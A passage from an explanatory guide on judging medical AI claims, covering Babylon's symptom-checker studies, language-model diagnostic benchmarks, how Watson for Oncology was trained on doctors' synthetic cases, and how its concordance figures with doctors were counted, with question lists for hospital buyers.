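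Babylon had also run a more realistic test, in which GPs acted as patients using 100 written cases. Seven other doctors and the software each took a history and listed the likely conditions. The software's list included the right one in 80.0 percent of cases. The doctors averaged 83.9 percent, with individual scores from 64.1 to 93.8 percent. By an independent judge's standard, the software's advice on where to seek care was safe in 97.0 percent of cases, compared with 93.1 percent for the doctors' advice.

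This test did require the software to ask questions, but the people answering were doctors, some of them Babylon employees, and Coiera noted that a person then had to translate their answers into terms the software recognised. A written case may not contain the answer to a question the software asks, so whoever enters the data has to guess, as a researcher explains in Imperial College London's *Study calls for improved methods of testing AI symptom checkers*. The cases also included no children, pregnancies or skin diseases because the software did not cover them, although a real patient with a rash could still open the app.

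One of the seven doctors did far worse than the rest. Coiera calculated that without that doctor, the human average beat the software on every measure of diagnosis. Dropping a participant after seeing the results would be bad practice, but a study has too few doctors if removing one of them changes whether the humans or the software did better.

Babylon's most impressive figure, 98 percent accuracy on common conditions, was also its least reliable. The company weighted each case by how common the disease is, so a few common diseases largely determined the result. The same weighting cut one doctor's score from 80.9 to 52.0 percent, largely because that doctor had missed one very common condition.

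Fraser, Coiera and Wong discussed the study in a letter published in *The Lancet* in November 2018, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*. They saw no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation" and thought it might do significantly worse, according to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018). They also commended Babylon for publishing its methods. Postelnicu reports in *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam* that they thought companies without a regulatory framework had little incentive to seek independent evaluation.

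Saurabh Johri, Babylon's chief scientist, replied that the study was a pilot and that the company had never meant to claim superiority over doctors in natural settings. He added that every doctor in the study was registered and saw real patients, and that even without the weakest doctor, the software performed much like two of the others. The paper's conclusion that larger real-world studies are needed supports his first point, but the publicity does not. Babylon's founder, Ali Parsa, had used the same results to promise people everywhere advice "on-par with top-rated practicing clinicians".

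Megan Mahoney, a Stanford researcher and co-author of the study, was more careful. In Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*, she called it "great for an internal validation study" but said she would never bring such a system into a medical practice on that evidence alone. By then people had used the symptom checker more than 1.7 million times, and Babylon had not completed a randomised trial. The journal version, Baker, Perov and colleagues' *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (2020), kept the role play and the 30 published cases but dropped the exam test.

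Babylon listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2021 and collapsed two years later. A contract to serve Wolverhampton, a city of 300,000, ended in 2022, eight years early, after only 5,000 people registered, according to the LSE. Babylon lost $221.4 million that year, and a planned merger then fell through, Medical Device Network reports. In August 2023 two American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy, and the health company eMed bought most of the British assets, according to Healthcare Dive (2023). The company failed for financial reasons, so the bankruptcy is not evidence that the software gave bad advice. Patients had used the software for years without a trial that could have shown whether it did.

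### Language models and Microsoft's diagnostic test

A score of 81 percent soon became ordinary for language models. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.6 percent in December 2022 and its successor scored 86.5 percent in May 2023. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports that such tests had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored too near the top for the questions to separate them. A supplier that advertises a pass in a medical exam today is therefore claiming something that other leading models can also do.

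Nori and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a harder benchmark from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with only two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only in response to a suitable request. A request for "blood work" is too vague, for example, so the system has to name a specific test.

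The published cases did not contain every result that a doctor or model might request. At first the gatekeeper replied that missing results were unavailable, but this could be taken as a hint that the request was off track, so Microsoft had it invent results consistent with the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had given the diagnosis away. A third model then marked each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or more counted as correct, because a diagnosis that close would leave the patient's care largely unchanged.

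Microsoft tested ordinary language models and a system of its own, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One simulated doctor keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would add little. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model was right in 78.6 percent of cases, at an estimated cost of $7,850 per patient for tests and visits. With the panel, o3 was right in 79.9 percent of cases at about $2,400 per patient, or 85.5 percent at $7,184.

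One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had swallowed hand sanitizer, a detail that a conventional exam question would probably have mentioned. On its own, o3 pursued a reaction to antibiotics as the cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in all, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel version asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

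Microsoft compared these results with those of 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, who averaged 19.9 percent. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. Microsoft barred them from using search engines, language models or other online medical sources, partly because they could have found the original cases. In practice, they would look things up and refer many of these patients to a specialist. The doctors also saw only the 56 newest cases, while the headline AI scores cover all 304. This difference did not favor the AI, which tended to do better on the 56. Most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

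The result is strong evidence that a language model can work through a difficult case by choosing its own questions. The claim "four times as accurate as doctors" needs qualifying, because the doctors were generalists working alone, from memory, on cases a journal had picked for difficulty.

Every patient in the test was ill, which is a more serious limitation for ordinary practice. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous disease. A system that finds all ten but also suspects the disease in a tenth of the others would send 99 people for tests they did not need. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure such false positives with Microsoft's benchmark. The system also did not have to cope with patients who misremember their symptoms or laboratories that lose samples.

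OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, tests something closer to what people type into a chatbot. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians helped write lists of what a good reply to each should include or avoid. A language model uses these lists to award and deduct points. At release, o3 scored 60 percent overall, but no model scored above 32 percent on a harder set of 1,000 conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI reported 46 percent on that set for GPT-5. These scores are shares of the available points, so 60 percent does not mean that 60 percent of the replies were safe. A reply can earn many points for thoroughness and still omit the most important instruction, which is why some tests score answers by potential harm. The conversations are also fixed in advance, so the test can't show what the person would have done next.

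### Changing the question and asking it again

An NHS consultant who criticised Babylon under the pseudonym Dr Murphy gave its symptom checker the same patient twice, changing only the sex. For a 59-year-old woman who smoked and had sudden chest pain and nausea, it suggested depression or a panic attack. For a man with the same details, it added serious heart problems and advised emergency care. Undark reports that Babylon acknowledged bias in health care as an issue but defended the checker's performance. Some diseases are more common in one sex, so the probabilities could reasonably differ, but leaving heart problems off the woman's list is alarming, and a test that included only the male patient would have missed that omission.

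*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea systematically to 18 very capable current models. The paper lists a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the great problems of mathematics, among AI's recent achievements. Its 544 test questions are easy by comparison, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They are grouped in families of four, and the questions in each family differ in names, order or layout but require the same skill.

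The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, and the same five models averaged 86 percent. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer had to be right.

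Across the models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. Repeating a question therefore exposes unstable answers, but finding consistent mistakes requires new versions of the question. When one of the 12 best models made errors in a family of four questions, they were usually confined to one question.

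The 86 percent figure can't be used as the reliability of a medical chatbot, because the questions were not medical, the researchers had chosen ones that some model had already failed, and 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People answered the first question in each family correctly 90.8 percent of the time, so the best models did better than a typical person on a single try. The researchers did not test whether people were consistent.

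But in 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model made a mistake that is easy to imagine in a clinic. It solved the familiar version of a changed puzzle or accepted a false premise. A medical system might similarly recommend the standard drug for an infection to a patient who is allergic to it. A hospital can write cases to test for this itself by taking questions the product answers well and changing one fact that should change the answer.

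### Questions to ask of any score

A buyer who is shown a score can ask the supplier:

- Who chose the cases, and which kinds of patient did they leave out? Did any of the patients have nothing seriously wrong?
- Did the system have to ask for the facts? If so, who answered, and who typed the answers in?
- Did the first answer have to be right, or did the supplier give credit for a longer list?
- How many cases were there, and how far could the score move by chance?
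- What were the doctors in the comparison allowed to use, and would they normally treat such patients?
- Could the model have seen the questions or answers during training?
- Did the supplier test the same model, at the same settings, that the hospital will get? In the test by Kelly and colleagues, cutting the amount of reasoning that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon does before answering lowered its consistent score from 80.5 to 63.1 percent. A cheaper model can do much worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 68.7 percent of the time on a single try, but its consistent score was 18.6 percent.
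- What happens to the score when someone repeats each question, rewords it, or changes a fact that should change the answer?

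## Checking what the system learned from

A test score measures how often a system gave the expected answer, but someone had to decide what that answer was. For Watson for Oncology, doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided. A hospital in Thailand or South Korea that bought the product was buying those doctors' opinions, so it had good reason to ask how IBM had collected them.

### How doctors taught Watson for Oncology

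The early plan relied heavily on the hospital's own records. InformationWeek's *IBM Watson Finally Graduates Medical School* reports that the partners combined the hospital's patient data with IBM's language software. Mark Kris, a lung cancer specialist, helped develop training cases based on 14 to 20 facts about each patient, such as tumour size and any genetic mutations. In 2013 The ASCO Post's *IBM's Watson Goes Through Basic Training in Oncology* reported that the hospital was using past patients' records, with identifying details removed, to teach Watson which facts to consider. Kris hoped that Watson would eventually compare each patient with others who had similar records.

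But the training included invented patients almost from the start. *Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013), a conference abstract about the lung cancer prototype, mentions "manufactured and anonymized patient cases".

The product that hospitals bought gave the doctors' choices priority over the literature. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) describes how Watson was trained for breast cancer. Watson proposed treatments for more than 550 test cases, experts at Memorial Sloan Kettering scored the proposals, and IBM fed the scores back into the system. A "recommended" treatment was one that Memorial Sloan Kettering preferred. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), a study that IBM funded, calls the training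 cases the system's "source of ground truth".

A buyer could easily have got a different impression from The ASCO Post's 2017 article *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care*. It included an illustration from IBM that showed Watson ranking treatments by the level of supporting evidence, which Memorial Sloan Kettering had selected.

STAT's reporters attended a session to train Watson on bladder cancer that year, and Scientific American published their account. Five IBM engineers met with three oncologists, who specialised in surgery, radiation and drug treatment. The group had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Tim Donahue, the surgeon, said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients and, in his experience, did not improve survival. The group also considered more chemotherapy combined with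 radiation. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," said Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist.

The doctors had to choose colours anyway. Plenty of evidence supported some of their choices, but the evidence for many others was unclear. A doctor using Watson in another country would see the same green for both and know nothing of the discussion behind it. Experts can reasonably give an opinion where no trial exists, since the patient still needs treatment, but the user should know that it is an opinion.

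Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that a doctor who rarely sees a particular cancer should be able to draw on the experience of the hospital's doctors, who had treated thousands of patients. That is a good reason to ask Seidman for advice but a weaker reason to rely on Watson, because an experienced doctor also remembers how patients fared, and the training passed on only which treatments the doctors preferred. Targeted Oncology's *IBM's Watson a Potentially Valuable Partner for Oncologists* reported that the developers still planned to connect Watson's choices with outcomes.

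### The training cases in IBM's internal slides

Andrew Norden, the IBM deputy health chief who publicly said that Watson, like a parachute, needed no trial, was much less confident in private. In June and July 2017, he presented two slide decks that circulated widely among Watson Health managers. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) quotes parts of both.

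Besides recording unsafe recommendations, the slides criticised the "inadequacy of the training cases". They gave the number of cases for eight cancers, ranging from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer, and noted that the number had been "determined without statistical input". One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer. The cases were synthetic, meaning doctors had invented the patient records to train the system.

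Whether 635 cases are enough depends on how the facts about a patient interact. If each of 14 facts could take only two values, there would be 16,384 combinations, and 635 cases would cover at most 4 percent of them. A system doesn't need to see every combination, because it can learn the effects of some facts separately. But a drug that suits a tumour may be dangerous for a patient who also has a second condition. The system has to learn that pairing from a case or a rule. A statistician could have helped IBM estimate how many such pairings the cases needed to cover.

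The slides also help in judging the public descriptions of the training. The trade magazine MM&M reported that a team had spent about 15,000 hours loading Watson with "thousands of patient cases" and 12 million pages of literature. Seidman estimated that a doctor spent 5 to 7 minutes entering each case. At that rate, all 635 lung cancer cases would have taken 53 to 74 hours. The doctors must have spent more time than that deciding what to recommend, as the bladder cancer session shows, and they had to make those decisions themselves despite the 12 million pages loaded into Watson.

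IBM said on its website in February 2017 that Watson compared patients with "thousands of historical cases". The number may have been right, since the range in the slides implies a total of between about 1,400 and 4,600 cases for the eight cancers. But "historical" is much harder to defend for patients doctors had invented. In 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, went further, saying that Watson "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". According to STAT, he also said it was critical for everyone involved to know what data the system had been trained on.

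Nigam Shah of Stanford University told STAT that people were led to believe they were getting the consensus of Memorial Sloan Kettering's "entire brain trust", when they were getting the consensus of a small subset. A buyer who knew that two doctors had taught the system about one type of cancer could at least have asked who those doctors were and whether their colleagues agreed with them.

The accounts conflict on whether the cases were real. At the bladder cancer session, STAT's reporters understood that later sessions would use real patients' cases, while the July slides describe the cases as synthetic. Memorial Sloan Kettering said the invented cases represented groups of its actual patients, so someone may have described them loosely. Or the plans for bladder cancer may have been different.

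IBM objected that STAT's report was not "an accurate or timely representation" (Fortune, 2018). It told STAT that it had released 11 software updates in the past year, including national guidelines for several cancers. The updates may have fixed some of the faults described in the slides. Norden had suggested basing the recommendations on standard guidelines, adapted to each location, with Memorial Sloan Kettering's own preferences identified separately. He also suggested adding training cases until they reflected the hospital's practice, with statisticians setting the minimum numbers. STAT could not establish whether IBM had done either. The system that Suwanvecho and colleagues describe could show national guidelines beside each option, but it still took its ground truth from the training cases.

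### What invented patients are good for

Memorial Sloan Kettering had a better defence of the synthetic cases than the headlines suggested. The hospital said the developers first used past patients' cases, in 2014, but IBM then found synthetic cases better suited to developing the product. It explained that standards of care change quickly, so past cases do not necessarily reflect the newest ones. It also said synthetic cases let the system learn several possible treatments for a patient, while a past case shows only how the hospital treated that person.

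Both reasons are sound for teaching the system. When the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer changed within a week, the hospital's existing records still showed the old treatment. A doctor could have written a case with the new treatment the same day.

Invented cases can also cover rare problems. If one ovarian cancer patient in 100 has a certain complication, and IBM had picked 106 real patients at random, the chance that none of them had it would be 0.99^106, or about 34 percent. A doctor writing cases can include the complication deliberately, but only if the doctor thinks of it. Jonathan Chen, also of Stanford, told STAT he would want some validation that the synthetic data were representative.

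Synthetic cases are much less useful for validation. Whoever writes a synthetic case also chooses its right answer. If Watson gives that answer, it has learned the writer's preference. Nobody can find out whether the treatment would have worked, because there is no patient. Synthetic records are also likely to be tidier than real ones. Lynda Chin, who led the separate Watson project at MD Anderson, told STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records, with their acronyms, shorthand and errors, was much harder than anyone had expected.

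Memorial Sloan Kettering did test Watson on real patients. *Assessing the performance of Watson for oncology, a decision support system* (Kris, Gucalp and colleagues, 2015) used "actual contemporary clinical cases", as its full title puts it. The ASCO Post reported that in early studies at the hospital, Watson agreed with the hospital's doctors for over 90 percent of early breast cancer patients but only 50 percent of lung cancer patients. In 16 cases of advanced lung cancer, 88 percent of the treatments given were among those Watson recommended or offered for consideration.

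The lung cancer result was a useful warning because Watson's answers differed from those of the hospital that had trained it. But even a perfect match would have shown only that Watson had learned what that hospital preferred. For validation, a buyer should want recent, real cases from a hospital that did not train the system, and specialists from elsewhere to judge the answers.

### One hospital's preferences in other countries

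At a 2017 breast cancer conference in South Korea, researchers reported that the country's national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often. The treatment may have been medically sound, but many patients could not realistically have received it.

Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, compared Watson's first choice with their Korean hospital's decisions for 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer and listed the reasons for 38 disagreements. Half of these, 19, involved patients whose surgeons had removed the tumour to try to cure them. The doctors wanted to give these patients S-1, a chemotherapy combination, on its own. Watson recommended chemotherapy with radiation for 13 of them and a different pair of drugs for the other six.

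Choi and colleagues explain that American doctors commonly add radiation after surgery and Korean doctors generally do not. Stomach cancer is more common in Korea than in Western countries and patients there survive longer, so it would be odd to assume that the New York approach was right. Other disagreements had little to do with national practice. Three patients wanted to join a clinical trial, and three refused a drug that insurance did not cover. For another patient, the Korean team chose to reuse a set of drugs that had worked well before, while Watson recommended something else.

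Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. Even in Taiwan, where doctors used American guidelines, they often gave lower doses. Leif Jensen of Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen complained to IBM that Watson gave too much weight to American studies and too little to large international ones. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it supplied Watson with international journals, including *The Lancet*, but this did not address the complaint because the journals did not determine the recommendations.

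The separation between Watson's advice and the literature shown with it probably also explains why the taxane recommendation in Taewoo Kang's case came with a study of patients with more advanced cancer. A doctor in New York may have had a reason to prefer the drug in a case like Kang's, and the system would then have searched for a paper to go with that decision.

Deborah DiSanzo of IBM claimed that data had removed the bias, but on its blog the company attributed low agreement on some Korean stomach cancers to differences in treatment guidelines and drug availability. A 2026 review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, covers 26 studies of Watson for Oncology and reports that agreement was generally lower where patients had limited access to the recommended treatments.

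A study's choice of patients can also hide this problem. Suwanvecho and colleagues compared Watson's advice with treatment at the Thai hospital, but included only cases in which Watson's options were available in Thailand, so their results can't show how often Watson recommended treatments that Thai patients couldn't get. They still found mismatches. For one 75-year-old with lung cancer, the hospital's panel judged the chemotherapy that Watson recommended too toxic at that age.

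Signs of the same problem appear within the United States. McNamara and colleagues showed breast cancer cases to three specialists in New Jersey, one of whom had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering five years earlier. She chose Watson's recommended treatment 84 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the others. With so few doctors, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also looked up the most common treatment for similar patients in a national database. In 17 of 88 cases, Watson marked that treatment as not recommended. This could mean that doctors need decision support, as the researchers argued, or that Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferences were unusual. The comparison can't show which explanation is right.

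Watson had one sensible safeguard. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* describes a manual listing the kinds of case the system did not support, such as lung cancer with isolated metastatic tumours. If a doctor entered such a case, Watson returned no recommendation.

IBM let hospitals customise the product to account for differences between countries. Doctors at Bumrungrad saw little point in this, because Watson was repeating guidance they had given it. "Our doctors say, this treatment is our own treatment, we know that," Nan Chen, who managed the hospital's Watson program, told STAT.

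That is a strong objection from a hospital with its own specialists. It is weaker for UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists and, according to Chen, benefited greatly from the modified system. Chen's company owned most of the hospital, so he had an interest in saying this, but the argument makes sense. Somebody still has to check whether the advice suits Mongolian patients and the drugs available to them, though, and a hospital without cancer specialists is badly placed to do it. Customising the system also creates a new version, so test results for the original may no longer apply.

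### Checking the sources of a language model

Tracing advice to its source is harder with a language model than it was with Watson. IBM could in principle have printed out Watson's training cases for a buyer to read. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read, and even its developer usually can't trace a particular recommendation to a particular document.

Local habits can enter at several stages. Some countries' guidelines and journals appear in the training text more often than others'. Developers then adjust the model using ratings of its answers, so the raters' preferences matter, much as Seidman's did. The company selling the medical product may add standing instructions and a library of documents for the model to search. A buyer may never learn much about the training text, but the seller should be able to explain its own instructions and library in detail.

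An answer may not come from the source it cites. In tests by Magesh and colleagues, legal research tools that searched real documents still cited sources that did not support their answers. A hospital can test a medical product by taking a trial version that no clinician is using and replacing the guideline it cites with a copy that recommends a different treatment. If the answer doesn't change, it probably came from somewhere else and the guideline was only attached as support, as the literature was to Watson's answers. Removing the guideline is a weaker test, because other documents in the library may contain the same advice.

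The Korean stomach cancer cases suggest another test. A hospital could describe a patient who has just had surgery and ask for treatment advice without naming a country, then ask again for a patient in Seoul and for one in New York. It could repeat the questions in Korean. Local specialists should judge the answers, since some of the advice ought to differ between countries. A language model has an advantage over Watson here because it has probably learned from the guidelines of many countries and can change its advice when told where the patient is, without retraining. But a busy doctor may not mention the country, so the supplier should put the hospital's location, guidelines and available drugs into the model's standing instructions.

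General tests cover some of this. For HealthBench, OpenAI recruited physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and one group of the benchmark's conversations tests whether replies suit local conditions and resources. That is much broader than asking one or two doctors at a single hospital. But a hospital in Ulaanbaatar can't learn from an overall score how well the model handles questions in Mongolian about the drugs in the hospital's pharmacy.

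Public disclosure helps only a little. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Such a summary can describe the main kinds of source, but an oncologist can't use it to find out whose guideline a particular answer follows. Many medical products also run on another company's model, so the seller may not know much about the training either. The seller should say so, because a buyer who knows about the gap can make up for it by testing more. IBM's website referred to historical cases, so its customers had no reason to look for a gap.

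### Questions for a supplier

Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* advises hospitals to ask whether a product has a track record with similar patients, and whether the supplier can show that it works on the hospital's own data before they commit. A hospital can also ask:

- Who decided what counted as a right answer during training? How many people were there for each disease, and where do they practise?
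- Which training and test cases came from real patients, and which did a person or another AI system invent? How did the supplier choose the number?
- Did anyone outside the organisation that trained the system test it on real, recent cases?
- Did the training use information about what happened to patients afterwards?
- Which guidelines does the system follow, in which edition, and what does it do when two of them disagree?
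- Can the user see whether a recommendation rests on a trial, a guideline or an expert's opinion?
- Which documents can the system search, who chose them, and does its answer change when a cited document changes?
- Has the supplier tested it in this country and in the languages that staff and patients use? Did the test leave out patients who could not get the recommended treatment?
- If the hospital customises the system, who checks the new version?
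- Which kinds of patient does the system not support, and does it decline to answer when a doctor enters one?

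## Reading studies of agreement with doctors

Even if a supplier answered all of those questions, the hospital would still not know whether the system's advice was any good. The published evidence on the quality of Watson for Oncology's advice mostly measured concordance, or how often it agreed with doctors. IBM publicised results as high as 96 percent, while a Danish hospital found about 33 percent. Differences in medical practice and in how researchers counted agreement both explain part of that gap.

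### The published figures

The best-known study came from Manipal Hospitals in India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice with the decisions of the hospital's tumour board on 638 breast cancers and reported 93 percent agreement. Manipal was an IBM customer. Three of the 11 authors worked for IBM's Watson Health division, and a fourth had retired from IBM Research.

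IBM presented more results at a large American cancer conference in 2017. At Manipal, Watson agreed with the doctors in 96.4 percent of 112 lung cancer cases, 92.7 percent of 124 rectal cancer cases and 81 percent of 126 colon cancer cases, according to Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors*. In South Korea, it agreed with them in 49 percent of 185 stomach cancer cases. Bumrungrad hospital in Thailand reported 83 percent agreement across several types of cancer.

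Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tried Watson on 31 virtual patients in 2017. The advice matched the oncologists' own practice for about a third of them, which STAT reported as about 33 percent agreement. It came fairly close for another third, and the oncologists thought it seriously flawed for the rest. The hospital did not buy the product. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 50 percent, so the Danish result may not be much worse than the Korean one. Unlike most of the larger studies, the Danish study separated advice the oncologists merely would not have chosen from advice they considered wrong.

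The 2026 review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* found concordance rates from 23.2 to 95.8 percent across its studies of Watson. The range is so wide that someone could cite a real study either to promote Watson or to cast doubt on it.

### What counts as a match

Watson labelled its green options "recommended" and its orange ones "for consideration". Suppose the treatment doctors chose was labelled "recommended" for 50 of 100 patients and "for consideration" for another 35. Concordance is then 50 percent if only "recommended" treatments count as matches and 85 percent if both groups do.

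Real studies show gaps about as large. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) reports 46.4 percent agreement on the narrow count and 87.0 percent on the broad one at Gil Medical Center in South Korea. Choi and colleagues got a similar result for stomach cancer at the same hospital. The gap was much smaller in a Chinese study of stomach cancer, *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020), because the doctors had often chosen treatments that Watson did not list.

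| Study | Patients | "Recommended" only | Including "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somashekhar and colleagues, first comparison | 638, breast, India | 46% | 73% |
| Somashekhar and colleagues, after a second review | the same 638 | 62% | 93% |
| Kim and colleagues | 69, colorectal, South Korea | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Choi and colleagues | 65, stomach, South Korea | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Tian and colleagues | 235, stomach, China | 43.0% | 54.5% |

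Even reviewers can mix up the two counts. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023) calls the colorectal results "highly variable" and contrasts 48.9 percent in a Korean study of 656 patients with the 87 percent from Kim and colleagues. But the 48.9 percent appears to cover only "recommended" treatments. On that count, Kim and colleagues found 46.4 percent, so the two Korean studies hardly differ.

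The broad count also depends on how many treatments Watson listed. Coiera (2018) pointed out in *Journal Review*, a critique of the Manipal breast cancer paper, that readers could not tell whether the "for consideration" list held two treatments or ten. A long enough list would usually include the doctors' choice. He suggested reporting how far down the list that choice appeared.

The right count for a buyer depends on who will read the list. An experienced oncologist can pick from several reasonable treatments, so the broad count may be fair. A hospital without cancer specialists needs the system to put the right treatment first, because nobody there is well qualified to choose among the others. Somashekhar and colleagues suggested that Watson might be especially helpful at centres with few breast cancer experts. For those centres, the 46 percent in the first comparison matters more than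 the 93 percent in the abstract.

### The second review at Manipal

The Manipal board had made some of its decisions two years before Watson analysed the cases, and new treatments had appeared in the meantime. In 2016 the researchers therefore asked the board to reconsider only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson. On the broad count, agreement rose from 73 to 93 percent. An earlier conference presentation had reported a rise to 90 percent.

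Andrew Norden of IBM, a co-author of the paper, wrote about the conference results in IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* and concluded that Watson had "stayed up-to-speed with the science". That could explain much of the rise in agreement, since the board could not have chosen a 2016 drug in 2014.

But the procedure could only raise the figure, as Coiera pointed out. The board had disagreed with Watson in about 172 cases, and the review turned roughly 128 of those into agreements. Nobody asked the board to reconsider the 466 or so cases where it had agreed. If it had rejected Watson's options in one in ten of those, the final figure would have been about 86 percent instead of 93.

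Doctors who see a hard case twice may also choose differently the second time for no particular reason, and some of the new choices will match the software's by chance. The researchers could have measured this by sending back every case, or at least a random sample of those where the doctors and the software had agreed. Without that, Coiera thought 73 percent was the only broad figure a reader could reasonably use.

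### Patients, guidelines and authors

Researchers usually left out the patients Watson did not support. The Manipal study excluded four types of breast cancer that Watson did not support, but its abstract does not mention the exclusion. Tian and colleagues excluded 63 stomach cancer patients for the same reason. Counting them as failures to match would have lowered the agreement rate from 54.5 to 43 percent. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants advice on all its stomach cancer patients.

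The overall agreement rate also depends on the mix of cancer stages. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled data from nine studies. For colorectal cancer, agreement on the broad count was 91 percent in stages I to III and 75 percent in stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. Lung cancer showed the opposite pattern, with 63 percent in the earlier stages and 91 percent in stage IV, though that difference could be due to chance. A hospital's overall figure could therefore differ from a published one just because its patients come in at different stages.

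Agreement also tends to be high when the software and the doctors follow the same guidelines. One program in the 2026 review, EasyOncology, turns guidelines into a decision tree, which is a fixed series of questions leading to a treatment. It agreed with a German tumour board on 99 percent of 1,873 prostate cancer cases. A high concordance rate is therefore not evidence of sophisticated AI, and if the guideline is out of date, the program and the board will both be wrong.

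A single missing treatment can lower concordance. In the study by Tian and colleagues, 55 patients received a drug combination common in China that Watson did not offer. Concordance would have been 77.9 percent instead of 54.5 percent if Watson had listed that combination as an acceptable alternative.

A Shanghai hospital got some of its preferences added to Watson while it was studying the system. Aikemu, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, reported 91 percent agreement for 250 patients. The researchers examined the disagreements and suggested changes, such as not recommending chemotherapy after surgery for patients over 80. Most of their suggestions led to updates, and agreement rose in most treatment groups. The changes may well have made Watson more useful in Shanghai, but the results for later patients came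 from a system the hospital had helped to correct. They are therefore weak evidence of how Watson would perform at a hospital that had not suggested changes.

People also did part of the work behind the concordance figures attributed to the software. At Manipal, two trained cancer doctors read the records and entered the facts Watson needed. Coiera noted that the researchers had not checked whether both doctors would enter the same case the same way. A hospital where a hurried clerk enters the facts might get different advice.

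Many early studies had ties to IBM, which is a reason for caution, but those ties did not always lead to flattering results. Researchers at Gil Medical Center, the first hospital in South Korea to introduce Watson, put both the low and the high agreement figures in their abstracts. The Manipal study, which IBM staff co-wrote, gives only the 93 percent figure in its abstract.

### The pooled result

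The nine studies in Zhou and colleagues' paper covered 2,463 patients, and Watson "recommended" the doctors' choice for 52.7 percent of them. The broad count was also possible for eight of the studies, with 1,807 patients, and the paper reports 81.5 percent agreement on that count.

The paper's subtotals for that count, 1,026 matches in stages I to III and 496 in stage IV, add up to 84.2 percent of patients, so the published total seems to contain an error. A more serious problem is that 1,000 of the 1,807 patients came from Manipal, and the breast cancer totals could be that high only if Zhou and colleagues used Manipal's figures from after the second review. With the figures from the first comparison, the pooled result would drop to about 77 percent.

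Pooling studies can make a result look more certain than it is. Agreement rates differed between the studies far more than chance would explain, and an average across breast cancer patients in India and stomach cancer patients in Korea does not describe agreement at any particular hospital. A hospital considering buying the system would learn more from the one or two studies whose patients and treatments most resemble its own.

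For seven of the studies, Zhou and colleagues could also break down the disagreements. Watson marked the doctors' choice as "not recommended" for 9.6 percent of patients. For another 6.3 percent, it did not offer that treatment or did not support the case. The first kind of disagreement is more worrying because it concerns whether a treatment is safe or effective, but a single concordance figure combines the two.

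### Agreement by chance

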